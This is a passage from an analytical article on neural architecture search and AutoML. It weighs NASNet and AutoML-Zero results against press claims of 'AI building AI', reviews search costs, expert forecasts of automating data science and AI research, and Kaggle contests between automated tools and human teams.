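On ImageNet, NASNet matched the accuracy of SENet, a human-designed network then available only as an online preprint, while using about 24 billion multiplications and additions per image instead of 42 billion. Among networks small enough for phones, NASNet was more accurate than the human designs by about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the winner depends on whether NASNet and the human designs are both trained with cutout, a technique that masks part of each training image, and the gap is small either way.

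The four-point lead on COCO is harder to interpret. NASNet supplied only the part of the detection system that extracts features from the picture, and people had designed the rest. The system scored 43.1 percent on pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels and 40.7 percent on pictures of 800 by 800. Its closest rival, RetinaNet, scored 39.1 percent on pictures whose short side was 800 pixels, so larger pictures may account for more than half of the lead. However, RetinaNet had a better training objective, which Zoph and colleagues thought might also improve NASNet's results.

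The new training technique probably doesn't explain NASNet's success on ImageNet. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used it on similar networks and found that it improved results there by only 0.3 percentage points. NASNet at least matched the best human-designed networks on large photographs and beat them when computing power was limited. This solidly supports a narrow version of the design claim, in which people supply the parts and the overall plan, and software arranges the parts.

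### From "child network" to "AI child"

In both papers, a "child" network inherits nothing from the controller, which is a different kind of network with a different job. When newspapers picked up the word in late 2017, they used it in its ordinary sense of offspring.

The first articles appeared in October, before Google's announcement. The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code* (2017) called AutoML a "self-replicating master" and claimed in its full headline that the code was better than that of "the researchers who made it". ScienceAlert wrote that AutoML had beaten human engineers "at their own game", though it correctly reported the scores of 82, 43 and 39 percent. Slate was more careful. In a passage that pbokelly (2017) quotes in *Google created machine-learning software that can program machine-learning software*, Slate reported the scores of 43 and 39 percent,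 then warned that AutoML could handle only "relatively basic A.I. tasks".

The second wave of coverage followed Google's post. Futurism wrote that the AI had created a "child" that outperformed all its human-made counterparts, and ScienceAlert reprinted the article. Slashdot repeated the story as *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans*, and that headline became the best-known version. The Week's *Google artificial intelligence creates its own AI ‘child’* drew on a report in Alphr and described a "fully-functional AI child".

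These articles contain several errors that a reader can check against the papers:

- According to Futurism's article, NASNet's task was to recognise objects "in a video in real-time". ImageNet and COCO consist of still photographs, and Google's post does not mention video. The Week attributed a similar statement, about photographs and videos, to Google itself.
- The same Futurism article described the system as "4 percent more efficient", with a mean average precision of 43.1 percent. The four points were a gain in accuracy at locating objects. NASNet was also more efficient, but that was a separate result.
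- IFLScience, in an article about Google's "AI children", wrote that NASNet could pick out the individual elements of a picture with 82.7 percent accuracy. That figure is the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess matched the label. The score for picking out objects was 43.1 percent.
- Feldman (2017), in *Googles Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts*, called the two datasets "industrial-strength neural networks".

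The parent-and-child metaphor led to another mistake. Futurism described AutoML as testing its child, NASNet, and using the results to improve it thousands of times, as if it were raising a single network. The search actually trained thousands of different networks and discarded nearly all of them, and it was the controller that improved from round to round. Futurism also asked what would stop the parent from passing unwanted biases to its child. NASNet could have been biased, but its biases would have come from the training pictures and the options people had allowed.

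Some versions made stronger claims. Tencent Cloud's *机器人生孩子* ("robots have children") introduced a translation of the Futurism article by saying that AutoML had invented an AI completely free of human control. A ColdFusionTV video on the same subject had more than 1.1 million views by March 2019. Net Literacy (2019) listed it that month for teachers and learners, with a description saying that Google's system "has learned how to replicate itself".

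However, the headline about outperforming anything made by humans does have a source in the conclusion of Zoph and colleagues' paper, which states that the network's accuracy "exceeds all human-designed models" in all cases. The paper's own table contradicts this, its abstract limits the comparison to published work, and its results section mentions the tie with SENet. But a reporter who relied on the conclusion would have written much the same headline in good faith.

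Some outlets reported the work accurately. The Independent also told the "child" story, but quoted Google's own description of the COCO score. BigDATAwire (2017) reported on NASNet but cautioned that building models remained costly and slow. It also quoted an analyst, James Kobielus, who said such tools sorted through "a huge range of alternatives". In the New York Times, Cade Metz had written that Google might "partly" take humans out of the work. Commenting on that article, Fast Forward Labs said the realistic promise of AutoML was "hard to grasp".

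Metz and MIT Technology Review both consulted researchers outside Google, and in WIRED's 2016 article on Facebook, an engineer said what his tool could not do. The worst errors mostly appeared in articles that rewrote or reprinted other articles. At each step a writer dropped a qualification, such as "published" or "some of the work", and nobody seems to have gone back to the paper.

### What a search cost

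Bengio objected to the amount of computing that architecture search required, which researchers measure in GPU-days. *AutoML* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a search's GPU-days as the number of processors multiplied by the number of days they ran.

Zoph and colleagues wrote that the 2016 search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. (Their footnote gives this figure in GPU-hours, evidently by mistake.) White and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*, put the time at two weeks, which would halve the total. The table shows what a single search would cost if a GPU rented for $1 an hour, or $24 a day. AmoebaNet is the network that Real and colleagues found by evolution, using NASNet's cells and operations, and DARTS is Liu and colleagues' method.

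| Search | GPUs × days | GPU-days | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 800 × 28 | 22,400 | $537,600 |
| NASNet, 2017 | 500 × 4 | 2,000 | $48,000 |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 450 × 7 | 3,150 | $75,600 |
| DARTS, 2018 | 1 × 4 | 4 | $96 |

The cheaper search, DARTS, lost very little accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, networks with about three million weights had errors of 2.65 percent (NASNet), 2.55 percent (AmoebaNet) and 2.76 percent (DARTS). A year later, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) cut the cost of the search to about $4 at the same price for GPU time, with slightly higher error than AmoebaNet.

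DARTS is so much cheaper because it doesn't train thousands of separate networks. At each point where a designer would have to choose one operation, the network runs all the candidates and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ pₒ × o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Here x is the input, o is one of the candidate operations, and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets the operation's share pₒ of the total. Suppose three candidates start with shares of one third each. The program alternates between adjusting the network's weights on one half of the training pictures and the α values on the other half, each time in the direction that reduces the error. If the shares end up at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the program keeps the first operation and deletes the other two. This method needs no controller, the network that the headlines had called a parent.

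GPU-days are a rough measure. The AmoebaNet experiments used an older and slower GPU than the NASNet ones, so the higher figure does not show that evolution is less efficient. Real and colleagues found that evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning on the same machines. The totals also leave out the rest of the research. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, which at 3,150 GPU-days a run comes to about 47,000 GPU-days, not counting the trial runs they used to choose settings.

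Even so, by mid-2018 the computing needed to run a search was no longer a serious obstacle, so any remaining need for experts had some other reason. Training the DARTS network on ImageNet took 12 days on one GPU, three times as long as the search that produced it.

### How much the search contributed

A search that takes little computing power could still leave the difficult part of the design to people. One way to test this is to choose designs at random instead of with the controller and see how much worse the results get. Suppose every design in a search space scores between 96 and 97 percent, and the best earlier network scores 95. Any design drawn at random would then beat the earlier network, and most of the credit would belong to the people who defined the space.

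When Zoph and colleagues made this comparison for NASNet, the best network found by reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point better on CIFAR-10 than the best found by random search. They noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 experiment, and took this as a sign that they had constructed the search space well. Liu and colleagues found that the best of 24 random designs had an error of 3.29 percent, compared with 2.76 percent for the design that DARTS chose. They also thought the strong performance of random designs reflected the importance of the search space.

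Later work was more critical. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) concluded that almost any randomly chosen architecture performed nearly as well as those found by search, and that most of the recent gains in accuracy came from manual improvements in training. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reviewed search papers from leading conferences and found none exactly reproducible. Most of those papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single run, so readers could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from luck. Random search with a fixed budget still often matches or surpasses more structured methods, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

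These results damage the idea that machines have design skills people lack. They do less damage to the practical case for automation, since a firm that gets a good network from random search still avoids paying someone to choose one. But the firm depends on experts who have already filled the search space with good options. Real and Liang made this point in the AutoML-Zero paper, writing that composing such spaces created "a new burden on researchers" and undermined the aim of saving their time.

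### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang, David So and Quoc Le wanted to remove the ready-made parts. In AutoML-Zero, a candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn uses the right answer to update the memory. The program is built from a set of up to 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. Real and Liang left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

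The search begins with empty programs. It then repeatedly draws ten programs at random, copies the best one, usually makes a random change to the copy, and deletes the oldest program in the population. A change might insert an instruction, remove one, or rewrite a whole function. The main experiment used 10,000 processor cores, and runs generally took five days. Real and Liang report speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, so a five-day run could try roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs.

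Such numbers were necessary because working programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for a trivial task, as few as one in 10¹² may be acceptable. Random search, which does so well with cells and layers, found no working programs once the tasks went beyond linear relationships, but evolution did. This is the best evidence in the three experiments that the search method itself can contribute to the result.

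The tasks were very small. The evolved programs had to tell apart two of the ten kinds of picture in CIFAR-10, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best program was right 84.06 percent of the time. A simple two-layer neural network, tuned with the same total computation, scored 82.22 percent, and a simpler linear method scored 77.65 percent. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat the simple network on the tasks used to select a winner. NASNet chose correctly among all ten kinds of picture 97.6 percent of the time. AutoML-Zero could not have got near that result, because its programs had no way to express convolution, the sliding filter on which good image networks depend.

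The programs contained ideas that researchers would recognise. The best one added noise to its input, multiplied features together, kept its learning steps at a standard size, and used a sum of its earlier weights when making predictions. Evolution also adapted the programs to the task. When Real and Liang started from a working neural network, a noise technique that helps with scarce data appeared in 8 of 30 runs with 80 training examples and in none with 800.

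The most striking result came from a separate, easier experiment, in which the search rediscovered a neural network and backpropagation (the standard way to work out how to change the weights in every layer). Real and Liang allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each function to match the known solution. They also generated the training data with another neural network, so they knew that a neural network would fit it. It is still remarkable that random changes produced working backpropagation code, but people had narrowed the search a great deal.

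Some evolved programs relied on an expression that happened to give a good setting for one group of tasks but would fail on others. Afterwards, Real and Liang had to recognise these expressions and replace them by hand, which they called time-consuming. They also had to simplify the code and remove pieces one at a time to see which mattered.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Evolving All by Itself*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, reported that the programs improved "generation after generation without human input" and that the software had replicated decades of AI research in days. The first claim is right about what happens between generations, since nobody intervenes while the search runs. But the claim about decades of research is much too broad, because AutoML-Zero found only a handful of the techniques researchers had developed in that time, on tasks small enough to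 test thousands of programs a second. Here too the researchers had encouraged the reading, by using the phrase "from scratch" for the algorithms in their paper's title. The article also reported, in suitably modest terms, their real hope that the method might one day discover new approaches to AI.

### What a benchmark can say about a profession

Before anyone can compete on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, people have to decide what to predict, collect and label the pictures, and choose the score. When software beats experts on the benchmark, that is good evidence that it can do the remaining step, designing the network. NASNet showed that human intuition was not the only way to arrange the layers of a first-rate image network.

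The effect on jobs depends on how much of experts' work is choosing and tuning models, which none of the three experiments measured. Suppose a team of ten spends 15 percent of its hours on this. If software did it all without taking any of the team's time, eight and a half people could do the work of ten. If the share were 80 percent, two people could do it. Even then, the employer might keep all ten and take on more projects.

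An experiment to test whether the software could replace experts would give a new problem to an organisation with no machine learning expert, let it use the software, and count all the labour needed to get a model that worked in daily use. In Google's experiments, by contrast, some of the world's leading specialists in neural networks chose the options, ran the searches and interpreted the results.

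That objection is weaker than it looks because specialists need to do such work only once. NASNet's cell also worked on large photographs and could be used to locate objects, and Google gave the trained networks away. As Thomas had argued, other people can then adapt a published design to their own data. Firms that do so need fewer people for that step, even if a person designed the network, as with SENet.

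## Dated forecasts by analysts, practitioners and AI researchers

Pichai hoped that neural network design would be widely accessible by 2020 to 2022, and other people made bolder forecasts with dates. Analysts predicted what share of data scientists' work software would take over, practitioners voted on when software would reach expert level, and AI researchers estimated when machines could do the researchers' own job. The dates range from 2019 to the 22nd century. They vary so much largely because the questions differed, and automating some tasks in a job is far easier than automating all of them.

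### Gartner's 40 percent

In January 2017, four months before Google introduced its AutoML, the research and advisory company Gartner (2017) predicted that software would automate more than 40 percent of data science tasks by 2020. It also predicted that "citizen data scientists" would produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than data scientists by 2019. Gartner used this term for people who build predictive or similarly advanced models but whose main job is outside statistics and analytics. An insurance claims manager who builds a model to flag suspicious claims would fit this definition.

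Alongside the first forecast, Alexander Linden, a research vice president at Gartner, said that companies would need fewer data scientists to do the same amount of work, but that every advanced project would still need at least one or two. Gartner also expected companies to use more analysis, which could offset the reduction in staff.

But Gartner's press release does not define a task, and whether the forecast was right depends on the definition. The table based on Karmaker and colleagues' account of the work in about 2020 has seven steps. One was the main focus of AutoML, software did part of three more, and people still did most or all of the other three. Counting only the AutoML step as automated gives 14 percent. Also counting each partly automated step as half gives 36 percent, and counting those steps in full gives 57 percent. Weighting the steps by the hours they take would give another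 figure. The press release also does not specify whether a task is automated once a product can do it or only once most companies use the product. Gartner's longer report for paying clients may have been more precise.

*Data science gets automated, but the devil is still in the detail* (Jackson, 2017) reported immediate doubts from Andrew Peterson, a data scientist at Soltius, which supplied SAP's business software. Peterson said that one SAP product already automated 80 to 90 percent of model building very effectively, but did not turn a business problem into a suitable model and data structure. He expected little to change in practice over the next three years. His firm sold automation, so he had no commercial reason to play it down. If his figure was right, software had largely taken over model building before Gartner made its forecast, and the remaining steps were difficult to automate.

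In February 2018, before its second forecast fell due, Gartner revised it to predict that by 2019 the analytics output of "business users with self-service capabilities" would exceed that of professional data scientists (Gartner, 2018). The revision dropped the word "advanced" and covered a larger group. A year earlier, Gartner had placed citizen data scientists between data scientists and ordinary business users, who did mainstream self-service analytics. The new forecast counted those business users too. A sales manager who filters a chart by region produces analytics output in this sense, so the new forecast may already have been true when Gartner published it. Testing the original version would require counting models across many companies and deciding which of them were advanced.

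In the 2018 release, Carlie Idoine, a research director at Gartner, also cautioned that giving people data and tools alone often did not work well, and that most users would need training and support to produce anything meaningful.

Researchers' forecasts about shares of tasks are also hard to score. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that 21.5 percent of "all tasks that humans are currently paid to do" could already be automated, and expected that share to reach 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2023, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify whether a surgical operation, for example, counts as one task or many.

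### What KDnuggets' readers expected

In 2015, KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, asked its readers when software would do most expert-level data science tasks. Of 255 voters, 51 percent expected this by 2025, and 19 percent answered "never". KDnuggets published the results as *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*, although the poll had not asked about unemployment.

Readers immediately noticed that nobody had defined "expert-level". One of them, Katharina Morik, argued that the expert level is always just above what software can do, so it rises with each advance. By that definition, the prediction can never come true. Gregory Piatetsky, who ran the site, instead proposed defining it as the work that data scientists with a doctorate or equivalent skill were doing at the time. This definition is better because it doesn't change as software improves. In principle, one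 could give software a set of projects from 2015 and count how many it completed as well as the experts had.

KDnuggets repeated the question in February and March 2020. According to its article *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020), 58 percent of the 636 respondents expected it within ten years. The median answer was eight to nine years, or 2028 to 2029, which was three or four years later than the median date in the poll five years earlier. The article opens with the question of whether AI will always be five to ten years away.

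The second poll is a rough check on the earliest forecasts in the first. In 2015, 23 percent of respondents said that software would do most expert-level work within five years or already did. By 2020, only about 9 percent thought this had happened. The two polls reached different people, so the comparison doesn't prove the early group wrong.

Neither poll represents the profession, because respondents volunteered, and people who liked or feared the idea of automation had more reason to take part. A random sample of 255 data scientists would have the usual margin of error of about six percentage points, but no such margin applies to volunteers. The mix of countries also affects the results. In 2020, 73 percent of Asian respondents expected expert-level automation within ten years, compared with 53 percent of those in the United States and Canada.

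Just over half of the 2020 respondents had never done a project with AutoML, but their overall forecast was close to that of experienced users. About 57 percent of those with no AutoML projects expected expert-level automation within ten years, as did 58 percent of those with two or more. The experienced group was more divided. Twelve percent of them thought AutoML had already reached expert level, compared with 7 percent of those with no experience, and 20 percent thought it never would, compared with 16 percent. These differences are small, and chance may explain much of the gap between the 12 percent and the 7 percent, since each figure represents about 24 people. Experienced users may also have tried AutoML on different kinds of work. It does nearly everything for someone who mostly predicts sales from one tidy spreadsheet, but very little for someone who spends months working out what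 to predict.

Two other polls were about demand for experts, which is closer to the replacement claim. In one of them, KDnuggets' 2017 *When Will Demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning Experts Peak?*, nearly 1,200 voters gave their views on when demand would begin to decline. The most common answer was four to six years, and the median was eight to nine years, or 2025 to 2026. About 60 percent of voters had two years' experience or less. Among those with more than 16 years' experience, over 35 percent expected no decline for at least 25 years, compared with just under a fifth of all voters.

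The article described demand at the time as having "a feel of a bubble" and expected data science to become a regular job with stable salaries, as web development had. A decline would therefore not necessarily mean that software had replaced anybody.

In 2021, after a blog post claimed that data scientists would be extinct in ten years, KDnuggets asked people what demand for data scientists would be in 2031. More than 3,800 people answered, according to KDnuggets' *Relax! Data Scientists will not go extinct in 10 years*. About 70 percent expected demand to rise, and only 6.6 percent expected it to fall significantly. Over 90 percent thought the role would change.

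Most respondents in 2020 expected software to do most expert-level tasks by 2030, while most respondents in 2021 expected more demand for data scientists in 2031. These expectations could both be right if cheaper models lead more companies to want them and people do the parts that software can't. The samples were also very different, with Asian readers rising from 17 percent of respondents in 2020 to 55 percent in 2021 and the share of students doubling.

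The table gives the position in December 2026. For the polls, it shows the majority or median view.

| Forecast | Due | Deadline passed? | What one would need to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2017: software automates over 40% of data science tasks | 2020 | Yes | A definition of a task, and of when it counts as automated |
| Gartner, 2017: citizen data scientists produce more advanced analysis than data scientists | 2019 | Yes | A count of advanced analyses in many companies |
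| Gartner, 2018: self-service users produce more analysis than data scientists | 2019 | Yes | A count of analyses of any kind |
| KDnuggets, 2015: software does most expert-level tasks | 2025 | Yes | An agreed list of what experts did in 2015 |
| KDnuggets, 2017: demand for experts begins to decline | 2025–2026 | Yes, or within weeks | Statistics on jobs and vacancies |
| KDnuggets, 2020: software does most expert-level tasks | 2028–2029 | No | An agreed list of what experts did in 2020 |
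| KDnuggets, 2021: demand for data scientists is higher | 2031 | No | Statistics on jobs and vacancies |

The forecasts about demand are the easiest to score because governments and job sites already count jobs and vacancies. The other forecasts sound just as precise, but for most of them, a determined supporter could argue that they came true and a determined critic could argue that they didn't.

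### When AI researchers expected to lose their own job

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 replied. About a hundred of these answered questions about when four occupations, including "AI researcher", would become fully automatable.

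In this survey, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. This is a much stricter standard than Gartner's or KDnuggets'. If machines could do everything in an AI researcher's job except decide which experiments were worth running, the job would not qualify. In the questionnaire for a later wave of the survey, the research group AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

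Respondents expected their own occupation to last longest. The table shows the median forecast, in years from 2016, for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do each job, grouped by where respondents took their first degree.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
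| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

For AI researchers, these figures correspond to dates between 2096 and 2140. People may overrate the difficulty of their own work, or they may know more about what it involves.

The dates also depend heavily on how Grace and her colleagues asked the question. They asked half of the respondents in how many years the chance of full automation would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years. For "AI researcher", AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median answers of 25, 50 and 100 years in the first group and 0, 1 and 10 percent in the second. The median answer for 2066 was therefore a 50 percent chance with the first wording but only 10 percent with the second. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

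The dates in the table are later than 2066, and later than most readers would guess from the first group's answers, because Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

Asking about tasks instead of occupations changed the answers even more. Respondents gave an even chance within 45 years that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an even chance within 122 years that all occupations would be automated. For the first wording, the simple medians were 40 years for machines that could do every task and 50 years for automated AI researchers. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, including AI research, so the respondents were inconsistent as a group and any single year is unreliable.

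Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, warned against comparing forecasts for tasks with forecasts for jobs. Respondents expected machines to manage "math research", defined as routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals, in about 43 years, much sooner than they expected the job of "AI researcher" to be automated. Grace suggested that the gap might exist because "AI researcher" is a whole job. A mathematician's job also includes more than proving theorems, so it should take longer to automate than the "math research" task.

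### The survey and the headlines of 2017

Grace and colleagues released their survey results in May 2017, the month Google introduced AutoML. A reader of both the survey and that year's headlines about AI that builds AI could easily have thought researchers were dismissing Google's work.

Most of the survey's respondents could not have known about Zoph and Le's architecture search, because the survey closed on June 28, 2016, and the search was published later that year. The survey therefore records what researchers expected before the result that prompted the headlines. Bengio's and Negrinho's comments are better evidence of what outside researchers thought of architecture search itself.

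Grace's distinction between tasks and jobs also removes most of the apparent conflict. NASNet succeeded at one task, arranging the layers of an image network. A researcher could accept every number in the NASNet paper and still think that machines would need another 50 years to do the whole job. Even Futurism's suggestion that premium pay might soon end is compatible with the survey, since salaries can fall long before software takes over a whole occupation. The survey does contradict the stronger impression, given by many press articles, that AI researchers were about to make themselves unnecessary, because the researchers themselves put that decades away even under the most optimistic wording.

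### How the date moved

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 follow-up, resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines that could do every task moved later during the years of AutoML publicity, from 2062 to 2076. However, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2019 survey changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of such machines, so the shift may partly reflect the new wording.

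Grace and others repeated the original questions in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared the waves. Relative to 2016, forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons had moved later, while the forecast for AI researchers had moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date for AI researchers came about 22 years closer among respondents who had to name a number of years, with a margin of error of 9 to 35 years. The 2023 respondents still placed it after 2047, their date for machines that could do every task, and before 2116, their date for the automation of all jobs.

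The 2023 survey also asked about some of an AI researcher's tasks. One was to download an open language model and train it further to improve its score on a chosen test, with no human help beyond a one-sentence instruction. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. The task is close to what AutoML's promoters had promised, a working model without an expert to train it. Respondents expected automation of the whole occupation to take decades longer.

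Respondents may have found the question about their own job unusually hard. They skipped its first wording more often than any other question, although 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, showed that the dates from the 2023 survey also depend on how one averages the answers. If five researchers put the chance of some event by 2050 at 1, 1, 5, 60 and 90 percent, the mean is 31 percent and the median is 5. For AI researchers, as for the other occupations he checked, using the median instead of the mean makes automation look less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. He advised against quoting a single year. Combining the questions on tasks and on occupations, he estimated that the median expert gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. A quarter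 of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

Newer evidence on the exact question is scarce. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In January 2026, the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it.

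Interviews suggest that the subject had become more pressing by 2025 than it was in 2017, when the usual worry was about salaries. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves, but not on when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. The sample is too small to provide a new median date.

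The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts whether AI might soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18 percent if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

Experts' recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI's programming ability would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of a recent set. The problems change over time, so later sets may be harder, but if experts can be four or five years off on a defined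 test, they could be much further off on when an entire occupation will become automatable.

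## Contests between automated systems and human experts

NASNet was compared with networks that people had already published. A more direct test of whether software can do an expert's modelling work is to give both the same unfamiliar dataset and compare the results. Most such tests use Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset.

### Ranks and medals on Kaggle

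Each contest has a question, a dataset and a scoring method. Teams get the right answers for part of the data and predict the rest. A public leaderboard shows their scores during the contest. A separate private leaderboard determines the result, so a team can't win just by adjusting its model until its public score goes up.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists the final ranks that earn medals. With 1,000 teams or more, the top 10 percent get at least a bronze medal and the top 5 percent at least a silver. Gold goes to the first ten teams, plus one more for every 500 that entered. In a contest with 3,500 teams, gold therefore ends at 17th place, silver at 175th and bronze at 350th. Small contests give medals to a larger share of teams, and with fewer than 100 teams the top 40 percent get one.

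### KaggleDays, 2019

In 2019 Google entered its AutoML in a live contest at KaggleDays in San Francisco. According to Lu (2019), in *An End-to-End AutoML Solution for Tabular Data at KaggleDays*, this was the first time AutoML had competed against Kaggle participants. The 74 teams of up to three people (76 according to Zoph, in *Neural Architecture Search and Beyond*) had eight and a half hours to predict manufacturing defects in batches of car parts from material properties and test results. Many entrants were Grandmasters, a Kaggle rank that requires five gold medals.

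Google's system led for most of the day and finished second by a narrow margin. It built features from the raw columns, searched for architectures and tuned hyperparameters. It then retrained the promising models on different parts of the data to see which still performed well, and combined the best. The run took an hour on 2,500 processors. Google's staff mostly monitored running jobs while the other teams analysed the data and tried ideas for features.

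The winners, Erkut Aykutlug and Mark Peng, used features they had invented and XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. Kaggle later worked out that merging Google's models with those of other teams could have improved the final scores, which suggests people and software had found somewhat different patterns in the data.

This was a fair test of Dean's recipe, in which computation takes the place of the expert. Three laptops with eight processor cores each, running all day, would have supplied about 200 core-hours, against Google's 2,500. With perhaps 12 times the computation of such a team, the software came close to beating everybody in the room. But the recipe also starts with data, and the organisers had prepared that for every entrant. Before the contest began, they had

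- decided that defects in these parts were the thing to predict,
- collected the records and matched each batch with its outcome,
- set aside the test data and chosen the score.

A manufacturer would need people to do all this, and then to decide what happens to a batch that the model flags.

It was also a single contest on one dataset, and the short time limit probably helped the software, since people need hours to understand a new dataset. Google's results in longer contests are harder to interpret. BigDATAwire's *Google Adds AutoML to Kaggle*, from November 2019, reports that AutoML beat more than 90 percent of daily submissions until the end of a four-week contest. It doesn't give a final rank, and because one team can submit several times a day, beating 90 percent of submissions doesn't necessarily mean beating 90 percent of teams. Lu also showed results from six Kaggle contests in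 which AutoML Tables, the product Google made from the KaggleDays system, beat a high share of the human entrants.

### AutoGluon and the contests of the past

A year later, Amazon researchers Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *AutoGluon-Tabular*. They ran six automated tools on data from 11 Kaggle contests and sent the predictions to Kaggle's server, which scored them against answers the researchers did not have. Their own tool, AutoGluon, needs three lines of code and the name of the column to predict.

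AutoGluon can tune hyperparameters, but in these runs it didn't, and it didn't search for architectures either. It trained a fixed list of standard models and stacked them in layers:

1. The program splits the training data into parts and trains several copies of each model, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy then makes predictions for the part it has not seen.
2. It adds these predictions to the table as new columns, next to the original ones.
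3. It trains the same kinds of model again on the wider table.
4. It takes a weighted average of their predictions.

Suppose a tree model predicts a 0.7 chance that a new customer will leave, and a neural network predicts 0.4. The second layer might have learned from other rows that the network is usually right about new customers, and so give a prediction closer to 0.4.

In two of the contests, AutoGluon placed 42nd out of 3,505 teams and 39th out of 2,920 after four hours of training. With 24 hours, it rose to 23rd in the first contest. All three ranks would earn silver medals by the usual thresholds. Erickson and colleagues wrote in their abstract that AutoGluon beat 99 percent of the participating data scientists.

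The average was much lower. Across the seven contests that all six tools completed, AutoGluon beat 70 percent of the teams, Google's AutoML Tables 63 percent and Auto-WEKA 21 percent. In a large contest, beating 70 percent of the teams is well short of a bronze medal. The comparison also favours the software because it was made after the contests had ended, when better methods were available. To a large extent, AutoGluon reused techniques that people had already worked out. Erickson and colleagues wrote that many of its tricks were well known to people who compete on Kaggle, and one of their sources for multi-layer stacking is the winning entry in the contest where AutoGluon reached 23rd place.

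A contest for automated systems that ended in April 2020 covered images, speech and text. Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on ten hidden datasets, with 20 minutes for each and no human help. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022), in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, report that the time limit ruled out architecture search and that the successful entries adapted pre-trained networks. All of the top nine teams had written separate instructions for each type of data. The systems then worked on new tasks without an expert, which gives some support to the claim that automation would make machine learning accessible to non-experts, but they are poor evidence that AI was designing AI.

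### Spreadsheets since 2025

Automated tools for tabular data have since improved greatly, but researchers now mostly compare them with each other. The main benchmark is *TabArena* (2025), which uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates.

AutoGluon's main rival there is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it the rows with known answers and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in one pass, without training on the user's data. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that, on smaller classification datasets, a single pass beat a version of AutoGluon that had run for four hours. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest variant, which uses extra computation on each problem, leads a newer AutoGluon by more than 100 points on the Elo scale used for chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. The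 two are not entirely rivals, since AutoGluon can now include TabPFN among the models it combines.

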